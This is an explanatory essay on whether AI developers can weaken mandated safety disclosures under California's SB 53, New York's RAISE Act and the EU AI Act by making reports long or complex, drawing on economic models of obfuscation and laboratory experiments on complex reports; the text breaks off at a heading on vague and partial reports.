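# Can mandated AI safety disclosures be diluted through volume and complexity?

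## What AI companies must publish about safety

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish documents about what those models can do, which dangers the company tested for and what safeguards it added. Until recently this was voluntary. California has required it since January 1, 2026, New York will require it from January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act places related duties on companies that bring such models to the European market. The laws are based on the idea that regulators, researchers, journalists and customers can press a company to do better if they can see how it handles risk.

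Mandated disclosure only works if readers learn something from it. One safety document published in June 2026 was 319 pages long. A document that long may show that the developer ran many tests and reported them all, but the result readers most need may also be hard to find among tables that few people outside the company can interpret. Can a developer fully meet its disclosure duty and still keep readers from learning what matters, by making its documents long, technical or hard to compare?

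The 319-page document was a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards (some companies call it a model card). A safety framework is a standing document that covers the company instead of any one model. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A transparency report is the set of items that the new state laws require a developer to publish whenever it releases a covered model. The developer can put those items on a separate page or include them in the system card.

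### Who must publish, and to whom

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and nearly all the safety content comes from this group. Because the threshold is based on computation, a company that reached the same abilities with less of it would fall outside the law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

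Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with some basic facts before or when it releases a new model. Large developers must also write, follow and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which an ability becomes a concern, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third parties took part. A single incident counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and a model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

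Developers report some safety information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records law. Only the attorney general can sue over breaches, and the penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the publication duties are already in force, and the state's yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports start in 2027.

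Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and required companies to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. Lawmakers gave up these provisions to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026 signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with text that follows California's law almost word for word. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original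 size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The remaining differences from California's law are modest. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. They must also file a statement of ownership and contact details with a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

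In the European Union, companies send most of the information to a regulator. The AI Act's strictest requirements for model makers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the EU's rules cover more models than any US state's, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

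The Act requires companies, in broad terms, to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Signatories write a safety framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report, and give both to the Commission's AI Office. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

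### Could federal law override the states?

An act of Congress could override both state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no such act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the past year's federal attempts to limit state AI laws: an executive order of December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge them, a White House framework for legislation in March, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported in April that the department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law, but Colorado rewrote that law before any court ruled.

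The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a July summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of the laws its pre-emption clause targets. The sponsors have since begun to rewrite the bill, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November version would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. The bill would also go beyond California's and New York's laws in a way that bears directly on dilution, by giving a federal official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and decide which changes to a framework count as material.

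### What the laws require about form

On form, SB 53 and the RAISE Act share nearly all their wording. The European rules come mainly from the Code of Practice.

| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Where readers find it | "Clear and conspicuous" publication on the developer's website | Full documents go to the AI Office. The public gets a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |
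| Length | No limit. Risk assessments and results appear as "summaries", a word neither law defines | No limit |
| Standard fields | Seven basic facts about the model, none of them a test result | A list of topics for the report to the AI Office, no common format for results |
| Redactions | Developers may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years | Developers may remove sensitive material from the public summary |
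| Changes to the framework | New version and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" | A changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and date |
| False or misleading statements | A ban on material ones, with an exemption for reasonable statements in good faith | No general ban for public documents. Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |

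The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was frank about the largest gap: SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The seven compulsory fields are the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A reader can learn all of that from a product page. For the results of dangerous-capability tests, where a common format would let someone set one company's model beside another's, each developer picks its own. (The EU does have a standard template for summaries of training data, a different subject.)

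A developer that publishes the required information as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card", counts as having complied. This sensibly spares companies from writing the same thing twice, but it also lets them put the summaries California requires anywhere in a 319-page document. An attorney general might argue that scattered fragments are not "clear and conspicuous" publication. The weakness in that argument is that publishing in a larger document satisfies the same paragraph that contains the words "clearly and conspicuously".

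Both statutes require brevity only in reports of critical safety incidents, which must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. These reports go to a state office, and the public cannot request them.

The rules on changes are also limited. SB 53 does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer first decides for itself whether it must explain a change. Neither state requires a list of changes or a marked-up copy. A company that altered a dozen passages could publish the new version and explain only the most defensible few, and a reader would have to compare the two texts line by line to find the others. The European changelog works better, at least for the regulator who receives it.

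The ban on misleading statements seems the obvious rule to use against dilution, but it is an awkward fit because it applies to statements. If every sentence in a system card is true, the state would have to argue that their arrangement misleads, and the developer would answer that it wrote in good faith. American courts have faced this problem in securities cases, where some judges treat a fact hidden deep in a filing as if the company had never disclosed it. Lawyers call this the "buried facts" doctrine. Neither state's AI law mentions it, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to AI disclosures.

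New York has slightly more room to act. Its new office may adopt rules and consider further publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. These could plausibly include a one-page summary or a shared table of results. But New York also requires a developer's framework to describe its practices "in detail", which pushes towards longer documents. The same sentence in California's law doesn't include that phrase.

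### What counts as dilution

A disclosure is diluted when it is complete and true, but its volume, complexity or layout keeps readers from learning as much from it as they could.

California's law requires large developers to publish a report on a new model by a deadline and to summarise the results of their risk assessments, and it bans materially false statements. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives a novice real help with one step in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer could report this accurately on release day, but in a table on page 240, after eighty pages of reassuring results and under a test name that differs from the one in its previous system card. Most readers would miss the finding, yet it is hard to point to a provision that the developer would have broken.

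Dilution can be hard to distinguish from omission. A summary that mentions "mixed results" and leaves the numbers to an appendix looks like an omission to someone who reads only the summary. The effect of length also depends on the reader. A biosecurity specialist may learn more from 319 pages than from 30, while a journalist with one afternoon may learn less. This is a difficulty for a law whose stated aim is to inform both the government and the public.

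The definition deliberately leaves out motive. Some complexity is unavoidable, because more capable models need more tests and an honest account of a test includes its caveats. Strategic complexity is what a writer adds beyond that because it serves the writer. Outsiders see only the total, so length alone proves very little. Better evidence would be a pattern, such as a developer writing plainly about its model's strengths but opaquely about its risks. Even that pattern could have an innocent explanation, since risks may simply be harder to describe. Some additions also serve the writer without hiding anything in particular. A lawyer worried about the ban on misleading statements will add qualifications to every paragraph, which makes the document harder to read whatever the lawyer intended.

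Dilution exploits processing costs, which are the time, skill and money a reader needs to notice a disclosure, extract the relevant part and use it. A developer can raise any of these costs without changing the facts it discloses. At two minutes a page, which is quick for technical prose, a 319-page card takes more than ten hours to read. Noticing may mean spotting that a framework has changed. Extraction means finding the pathogen result and working out that it corresponds to a differently named test from last year. Use means judging whether the test was any good, which most readers lack the expertise to do. An AI system can cut the reading time sharply, but its summary helps only if it picks out the right finding, and someone still has to judge how much weight that finding deserves.

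### Investors and the other readers

Company filings are an obvious model for lawmakers who want companies to report on themselves. American companies have filed regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since the 1930s, including the annual report known as the 10-K, and the system lets a government demand openness without telling a company how to run its business. SB 53's findings do not cite this system, but AI disclosure laws closely resemble it. They share its language about "material" and "misleading" statements, and New York put its AI office inside a financial regulator. Researchers have also studied for decades whether firms hide bad news in long or difficult filings, and no comparable research exists on AI disclosures. The comparison is useful, but it does not hold in several respects.

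Researchers can measure how quickly investors absorb a company filing by watching its share price as traders react. No market figure shows whether the readers of a system card understood it. Some AI developers, including Alphabet and Meta, are listed companies, but their shares respond to expected profits and may hardly move in response to a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps someone kill strangers. SB 53, California's AI law, also provides that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage under the act, which excludes the kind of loss that securities law is most concerned with.

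AI safety disclosures are also harder to compare than 10-Ks. Thousands of listed companies file 10-Ks, so an analyst can compare one retailer's report with fifty others, and a statistician can detect small effects of wording. Only a handful of companies train models above the legal thresholds. If they all write long, idiosyncratic documents, readers have no typical document to compare them with.

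The most important difference between AI safety disclosures and financial ones is who bears the risk. An investor who finds a 10-K impenetrable can refuse to buy the shares, or pay less for them, which gives the company some reason to write clearly. People who might die in an engineered epidemic can't put that pressure on an AI company. Most will never open a system card, and they depend on others to read it for them. Clients often pay analysts to read financial filings, while the researchers, journalists and advocates who read AI documents have much less money behind them. But there are few enough AI documents that each may get closer expert attention than an obscure company's 10-K.

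In finance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office must review AI incident reports, but neither state's law requires any official to read the frameworks and transparency reports that companies publish. In Europe, the AI Office at least receives the full documents and can ask questions about them.

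## Economic models of why a company might choose a complex report

If no official has to read a company's safety documents, the pressure to write them clearly must come mostly from the company's own interests. According to an old argument in economics, those interests are strong enough. A firm with good news wants people to know it, so it reports the news clearly. Readers start to suspect the firms that don't, so the better firms among those report clearly too. In the end nearly every firm has disclosed. Economists call this unravelling. The argument goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and a paper Paul Milgrom published the same year.

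In the original argument, a firm chooses between disclosing and staying silent. A disclosure law forbids silence, but a report that nobody can follow may serve a firm with something to hide almost as well, so the argument still applies with complexity in place of silence.

### Unravelling in numbers

Suppose there are ten firms, one at each quality level from 1 to 10. Every firm must publish a true report. Readers learn a firm's quality exactly from a simple report, but they can't understand a complex one and have to guess. Each firm wants readers to rate it as highly as possible, and readers know all this.

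If all ten firms write complex reports, readers' best guess for each firm's rating is the average, 5.5. That is much too high for firm 2 and much too low for firm 9. Firms 6 to 10 would all get a higher rating by writing simply, so they do, and readers then lower their guess for the firms still writing complex reports.

| Firms still writing complex reports | Readers' guess for them | Firms that gain by switching to a simple report |
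|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 55 ÷ 10 = 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Only the worst firm still writes a complex report, and readers guess its quality correctly anyway. If real markets worked like this, a disclosure law would need no rules about clarity.

The result depends on readers who notice that a report is complex, ask why, and mark the firm down. Now suppose that 40 percent of readers are naive and always guess 5.5 for a complex report, while the other 60 percent reason as before. When firms 1 to 3 write complex reports, the careful readers guess 2, and the average guess is

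0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 + 1.2 = 3.4.

Firm 3 now gets 3.4 from a complex report and would get 3 from a simple one, so it stays complex, and firms 1 and 2 gain even more. If firm 4 joined them, the careful readers would guess 2.5 and the average guess would be 2.2 + 1.5 = 3.7. Firm 4 gets 4 by writing simply, so it does not join, and the unravelling stops with firms 1, 2 and 3 still writing complex reports.

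The worst firm gains the most from naive readers, 2.4 points compared with 0.4 for firm 3. Among the better firms, firm 4 gains from complexity only if more than half of readers are naive, firm 5 only if more than 80 percent are, and firms 6 to 10 never gain. The 40 percent share of naive readers is invented, but *Complex Disclosure*, a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, found that readers systematically misjudged complex reports.

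Unravelling can stop even when every reader is careful. Suppose there are twenty firms, two at each quality level from 1 to 10, and one firm in each pair does work too technical for a simple report. Those ten firms have an average quality of 5.5. If firms 1 to 4 among the others also write complex reports, readers' best guess of the quality behind a complex report is (55 + 10) ÷ 14, or about 4.6. Firm 4 does better with that estimate than with a simple report. Firm 5 would get only 70 ÷ 15, or about 4.7, from a complex report, so it writes simply. Four of the ten firms that had a choice are now hiding, one more than when 40 percent of readers were naive. Readers can't justify a lower estimate, because most of the complex reports come from firms that had no choice. Accounting theorists have used a similar device since Ronald Dye's 1985 model, in which some managers have nothing to disclose,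 so silence doesn't prove bad news.

The twenty-firm version is probably more worrying for frontier AI, because even a developer with nothing to hide will struggle to explain its dangerous-capability tests simply.

### Good news can be complicated too

So far a complex report has been worthless to its readers. Many real ones aren't, because detail is often exactly what an expert wants. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, built a model that allows for both possibilities. A manager has to disclose some news and wants to raise the share price, which is an average of what sophisticated and unsophisticated investors believe the firm is worth. The manager can choose among three reports:

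- A simple report reaches both kinds of reader in the same way, but simplifying loses information, so some of the time nobody learns the news from it.
- A complex-informative report contains all the detail. Sophisticated readers learn the news exactly and unsophisticated readers learn nothing.
- An obfuscated report contains irrelevant detail or needless jargon. Sophisticated readers sometimes work out the news, and when they can't, they at least realise that the manager has obfuscated. Unsophisticated readers learn nothing and can't distinguish it from a complex-informative report.

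In one of the paper's numerical examples, half of the investors are sophisticated, a simple report conveys the news 30 percent of the time, and sophisticated investors extract the news from an obfuscated report 30 percent of the time. A randomly chosen investor then has a 50 percent chance of learning the news from a complex-informative report, 30 percent from a simple one and 15 percent from an obfuscated one.

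A manager with excellent news wants as many investors as possible to learn it, and chooses the complex-informative report even though half of them won't understand it. A manager with terrible news wants as few as possible to learn it, and obfuscates. A manager with moderately bad news would also like to soften it, but sophisticated investors know that obfuscators tend to have terrible news and would assume the same of this manager. This manager therefore chooses a simple report, which softens the news a little without attracting that suspicion. As in the twenty-firm example, the arrangement doesn't unravel because some managers have no choice about how they write.

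In this model, a developer with unusually thorough tests and a developer with alarming results might both publish 300 pages. Aghamolla and Smith also show that investors would have strictly more information if no firm could obfuscate. Part of the loss arises because firms with good news sometimes hold back detail that readers might mistake for padding.

The pattern changes if experts are so scarce, or simplifying loses so little information, that the average reader learns more from a simple report than from a detailed one. Firms with good news then write simply, and the worst firms obfuscate. Long documents can therefore be a good sign from an AI developer that mainly wants to impress specialists. A developer that mainly wants to reassure politicians and the public should be eager to publish a short, clear summary if its results are good, so the lack of one is more suspicious.

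Aghamolla and Smith looked for their predicted pattern in 203,749 quarterly reports that listed American companies filed between 1994 and 2019. They measured how good each firm's news was by the movement of its share price in the three days around the earnings announcement, and used this to sort the reports into ten groups. They then compared the groups' average scores on the Fog index, which rates text as harder to read when it has longer sentences and a larger share of long words. The reports with the worst and the best news were harder to read than those in between. This U-shaped pattern also appeared in other measures of complexity, and it was stronger at firms where large institutions owned more of the shares, as the model predicts.

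But the U is very shallow. The regression estimates imply that a report scores about 0.12 points higher on the Fog index when the share price falls 20 percent than when it doesn't move, and about 0.09 points higher when it rises 20 percent. The typical score is around 19.6, so no reader would notice the difference. The U could also have an innocent cause, since a firm with extreme results usually has unusual events to explain. Aghamolla and Smith tried to remove this effect by adjusting for how complicated the analysts' language was on the firm's earnings calls. The U remained, but they call their analysis exploratory.

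Bertomeu (2023) is more doubtful about the model in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, a published discussion of the paper. The model needs suitable values for at least five parameters, and the U-shape appears only if a simple report is more informative than an obfuscated one and less informative than a detailed one. More seriously, in the outcome that Aghamolla and Smith always find, investors treat a simple report as bad news on average, whereas studies of real investors mostly find that they distrust complex reports.

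Bertomeu offers a simpler version with one parameter, the chance that investors extract the news from a detailed report. Suppose that chance is three in four and firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Firms in the bottom half obfuscate, firms between one half and two thirds send a simple message that they are above average, and firms above two thirds publish the full detail. The pattern is still U-shaped, but a simple report is now good news. In both versions, the firms with the worst news choose the report from which readers learn least.

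### Complexity can pay when readers are rational

Complexity can be profitable even if no reader is naive, simply because reading takes time. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, cite mattress shopping as a reason to doubt unravelling. In their model, several shops sell the same product, and a shopper has to spend time in a shop to learn its price. Each shop decides how much time that takes. The more time a shopper has already spent, the more they mind spending another hour. A shop that wastes the first hour therefore makes a visit to the next shop less attractive, and can charge a little more without losing the customer. Every shop has this incentive, so shoppers lose both time and money.

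A company choosing an AI supplier might be in a similar position. An employee with one day to compare the safety of three models may spend all of it on the first system card. The analogy is loose, because a tired shopper in the model buys from the shop they are in, while many readers of safety documents buy nothing. In the model, if something outside the shops' control makes shopping quicker, the shops also add enough obfuscation to cancel out the gain. AI tools that summarise long documents make reading quicker, so by the same logic companies might respond by writing longer documents. This would work only if the tools tired as people do, and they probably don't.

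*Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models a situation closer to a regulator's. A maker submits a product and its file to a certifier, who decides whether to approve the product. The certifier chooses how closely to study the file, and a more complex file takes more effort to understand. The maker knows whether the product is good or bad. Makers of bad products make their files as complex as those for good products, since any other level would give them away. Makers of good products therefore in effect set the level of complexity, and one would expect them to want a clear file and a careful certifier.

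Makers simplify their files if the certifier leans towards rejection. Suppose that 80 percent of products are good, and that the certifier loses 1 by rejecting a good product and 10 by approving a bad one. The average loss would be 0.2 × 10 = 2 from approving without reading and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from rejecting without reading. This certifier rejects unless the evidence is good, and becomes even more demanding when the file is hard to understand, so makers simplify. If the loss from approving a bad product is only 2, the average loss from approving without reading falls to 0.4. The certifier then leans towards approval, and approves on weaker evidence when it understands less of the file. Even makers of good products may then prefer extra complexity, because a careful certifier might reject their products by mistake. Perez-Richet and Prady show that this happens when even a diligent certifier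 can't separate good products from bad ones very reliably.

Both conditions seem to hold for AI. The tests are new and disputed, so even a careful reader will often remain unsure. No official in California, New York or the European Union has to approve an AI model before its release, so it goes on sale unless someone finds a reason to object. Under the economic model, requiring developers to persuade a regulator before release would give them a reason to write simply that they lack under present laws.

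*The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which a consumer gets imperfect information about a product before deciding whether to accept it. If the consumer would accept the product without that information, the designer of a good product has a reason to make it complex, because the information could only lead to a mistaken refusal. If the consumer would otherwise refuse, the designer of a bad product has a reason to make it simple, because the information might lead to a mistaken acceptance. Like the designer of a good product, a trusted AI developer might write opaquely about a worrying test result because it believes journalists would misread it. The report would still be diluted, because readers would learn less from it.

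However, Jiang, Lu and Sapra (2024), in *When to force firms to shut up*, find that a firm may itself prefer to publish a summary when unsophisticated investors understand very little of the details.

### Do the conditions hold for AI developers?

Taken together, the models suggest four conditions under which a company would benefit from diluting its disclosures: it has a stake in looking good, readers can't tell necessary complexity from added complexity, readers have few similar reports to compare, and the company loses little by publishing a report that is hard to read. The models don't establish that any company does this.

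AI developers have an incentive to look safe, because they sell to businesses and governments, and because legislators who find their reports frightening may pass stricter laws. This incentive is weaker than the one in the economic models, where the manager cares only about readers' beliefs. A customer may choose the most capable AI system whatever its system card contains, and a startling test result can even work as advertising. The economic models also assume that the manager knows whether the news is good or bad. A developer knows its test results but often doesn't know how dangerous its system is, so some vagueness will reflect honest uncertainty.

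The second condition, that readers can't tell necessary complexity from added complexity, fits best. Aghamolla and Smith quote a 1998 passage in which Warren Buffett gave three possible reasons he couldn't understand a company's filing: he lacked the technical knowledge, the writer didn't understand the subject either, or the company didn't want anyone to understand something it had to mention. A system card can be hard to understand for the same three reasons, and its reader has less information for telling which one applies. In these models, specialists restrain obfuscation because they recognise it. An outside biologist can recognise jargon in a system card, but without the developer's internal data can't easily tell whether the developer changed a test because the old one had stopped working or because the new one gave a more comfortable result.

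The models contradict each other on the third condition, comparison with rivals. Asriyan and colleagues find that less competition leads to more complex products of lower quality, because consumers with nowhere else to go will accept them. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, competition causes obfuscation, and a monopolist would have no reason to obfuscate. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, with several companies competing hard for customers. The small number of companies probably matters more for what readers can learn than for how hard the companies compete, because readers can't penalize an abnormal report without a typical one to compare it with.

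Finally, a true but unreadable report costs a developer very little. California's maximum fine for a violation is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. European fines can be far larger, but a complete, hard-to-read report may not break any rule in either place.

The remaining deterrent is readers' suspicion, which is also the main penalty in most of the models. It works only if enough capable people read closely, and they may have little reason to. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2025) prove that when people benefit from acting as others do, those who could understand a complex disclosure sometimes choose not to analyse it because they expect that others won't understand it. An official or a large customer who finds something worrying on page 240 of a system card may be in the same position if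 doing anything about it requires support from people who haven't read that far.

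## Laboratory experiments on complex reports

In most of the economic models, readers' suspicion keeps reports clear, but we can't learn from a model how suspicious real readers are. It is also hard to learn this from company filings, because an outsider rarely knows whether a difficult report had to be difficult. In a laboratory, an economist can give the writer something so simple to report that any complexity is the writer's choice.

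### Hiding a number in a sum

Jin, Luca and Martin tested complex reports in *Complex Disclosure*. They ran 29 sessions at a Harvard Business School laboratory with 294 people, none older than 25 and most of them undergraduates. Each session had 30 rounds. In every round, software paired people anonymously and at random, with one as the writer and the other as the reader. The writer saw a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Writers could not lie about the number or withhold it. They chose only how many numbers, from 1 to 20, the reader would have to add up to find it. If the writer chose 1, the reader saw the secret number itself, but if the writer chose 20, the reader saw a table of 20 whole numbers between −10 and 10 and had 60 seconds to add them up without paper or a calculator.

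Writers earned more when readers guessed higher, and readers earned more when their guesses were closer to the secret number. Everyone knew both rules. After each round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

Only 43 percent of reports had five or fewer numbers to add up, and 38 percent had 15 or more. If unravelling had worked, every writer with a 2 or more would have sent a single number, and readers would have taken any long report to mean 1. In the table, a positive error means that readers guessed too high on average.

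| Secret number | Reports with 15 or more numbers | Reports with 5 or fewer | Readers' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | +1.18 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | +0.94 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | +0.40 |
| 4 | 49% | 28% | +0.23 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | +0.17 |
| 6 | 25% | 46% | +0.03 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | −0.11 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | −0.28 |
| 9 | 13% | 73% | −0.37 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | −0.40 |

More than half of the writers with a 1 or a 2 sent the full 20 numbers, and more than half of those with a 9 or a 10 sent just one. Writers with a 2 earned on average about 12 cents more a round than they would have if readers had always guessed correctly, so people evidently don't need much of an incentive to make a report hard to read.

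The median guess was correct for every secret number, so most readers got the sum right and a minority made large mistakes. Some of those mistakes came from the computer, which entered a random guess when the 60 seconds ran out. This happened with about a tenth of the 20-number reports. Without those rounds, the average error falls from 1.18 to 0.95 for a secret number of 1, and from 0.94 to 0.66 for a 2. Readers also couldn't guess below 1, so any wrong guess about a secret number of 1 was too high.

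Hiding was still profitable after thirty rounds of feedback, and writers learned to hide better. Those whose number was 10 sent an average of 5.8 numbers in the first ten rounds and 2.5 in the last ten, while those whose number was 1 went from 14.5 to 16.0. Readers' typical error on reports of 15 or more numbers, whether too high or too low, shrank from 1.27 to 1.00, but they still guessed too high when the writer's number was low or middling. In separate sessions without feedback, 66 people made errors of about the same size on long reports as the main group did.

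Writers with a bad number (1, 2 or 3) sent a short report 16 percent of the time, giving up money to do so, and they did this about as often at the end as at the beginning. Some of them seem to have thought it was the decent thing to do. When they were readers, these writers were also somewhat more likely to guess one too high on another person's short report, which gave that person a little extra money.

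### Why readers guessed too high

Readers may not have realised that writers use long reports to hide low numbers. Economic theorists usually assume this kind of naivety, so the three economists tested for it. After the last round, they asked everyone to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Of the 294 participants, 12.6 percent gave an estimate that was too high, and the economists counted them as naive.

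When asked to estimate the true average behind the long reports, people answered 2.5 on average. It was 3.6, so they were if anything too suspicious of them. Yet their guesses during the game, with such a report in front of them, averaged 4.2, so they trusted their own reading of each report despite distrusting long reports in general.

The economists think the explanation is overconfidence. They gave 160 of the participants a test of four questions, each a sum of 20 numbers, and then asked them how many they had got right. A third (33.8 percent) overestimated their scores, by about one and a half questions on average. Participants' estimates of other people's scores were, on average, exactly right.

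Among reports with 15 or more numbers, the true number was 7 in only about 5 percent and 1, 2 or 3 in more than half. A reader who adds up such a report and gets 7 should therefore wonder whether they made a mistake, but a reader who is overconfident in their arithmetic won't.

To separate naivety from overconfidence, the economists built a model of a reader facing a long report:

1. The reader starts with beliefs F(b) about how often each secret number b lies behind a long report.
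2. Adding up gives x = b + e, where e is the reader's arithmetic slip, and G(e) is the chance of a slip of that size.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the secret number is b, given the sum x, is proportional to F(b) × G(x − b).
4. The reader makes the guess with the highest expected payment, except that about 7 percent of the time a confused reader guesses at random.

A naive reader has the wrong F and believes all ten numbers are equally likely, while an overconfident reader has the wrong G and expects too few slips. The economists estimated G from the maths test and the rate of confusion from people's mistakes on short reports, so they didn't tune either to fit the guesses they wanted to explain. They then compared different versions of the model with what readers did, leaving out rounds where time ran out.

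| Average error on reports of 15 or more numbers | Secret number 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual readers | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model: no bias | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Model: 12.6% of readers naive | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model: overconfident readers | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| Model: both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 |

Adding overconfidence brings the model's predictions close to what readers did, and adding naivety as well barely changes them. But unbiased readers would also overestimate the lowest numbers by 0.71, because mistakes near the bottom of the scale mostly push guesses upwards. A writer with terrible news therefore gains from complexity even when readers are unbiased. Bias matters more for writers with middling numbers. Unbiased readers would underrate a 5 in a long report, so its writer would do better to write simply, and unravelling could begin. With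 overconfident readers, the writer has no reason to switch, because they slightly overrate the 5.

The case for overconfidence is good but indirect, because the economists did not experimentally vary how confident readers were. The evidence is the fit of the model, which treats all readers as one average person, and a correlation between overconfidence and guesses. For each extra question by which people overrated their test score, they guessed about 0.24 higher on long reports. The economists also told 70 people exactly how often each answer would come up in a second maths test, where low answers were the most common, as in the game. Those people still overestimated a 1 by 0.95 and a 2 by 0.82, compared with 1.33 and 1.27 in the game, but the group was too small to show whether the information helped.

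If overconfidence is the main cause, warning people that companies bury bad news in long documents won't help much, because most of these readers already believed it. The economists conclude that requiring simplicity may matter as much as requiring the truth.

### Silence is easier to see through

In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, the same three economists (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) gave writers a secret number from 1 to 5 and let them reveal it or stay silent. In the main sessions, 324 people played 45 rounds. About 95 percent of the writers with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. Silence was the right choice for them because readers weren't suspicious enough of it.

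Participants who learned the true number only if the writer revealed it never reached full unravelling, while those who learned it after every round eventually did. Late in some sessions, Jin and colleagues told participants how often writers with each number had revealed it, but this general information did not substitute for feedback after every round, and unravelling remained incomplete.

Readers learned not to be fooled by silence when they were told the truth after every round, but the same kind of feedback helped them much less with complex reports. The comparison isn't exact, because the two games also differ in other ways, including the range of numbers and the number of rounds. A plausible reason is that silence leaves readers with only the writer's motive to consider, while a long report lets them work out an answer of their own and believe it. If that is right, a law that forbids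 silence but permits any amount of complexity would let writers switch to a tactic that often misleads even experienced readers.

Readers of AI safety documents get hardly any feedback of this kind. A developer may say that its model gives little help with making a weapon, and outsiders may not learn for years, if ever, whether that was true.

*Complex Disclosure* also describes an experiment by de Clippel and Rozen (2020) that resembles the earlier example of twenty firms, half of which had to write complex reports. The secret number was the size of the larger of two groups of balls, one red and one blue, and writers could make readers count the balls. A writer's choice took effect only some of the time, so a reader could never be sure that a difficult display was deliberate. Most writers with a reason to hide the number chose the difficult display.

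Complexity can also raise prices. In an experiment by Kalaycı and Potters (2011), summarised in the same paper, sellers set both a product's price and how hard its quality was to calculate. Buyers made more mistakes with the complicated products, which also had higher prices. But the buyers were under heavy time pressure and knew nothing about the sellers' incentives, so the experiment can't show whether they would otherwise have been suspicious of the complexity.

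### Vague and partial reports

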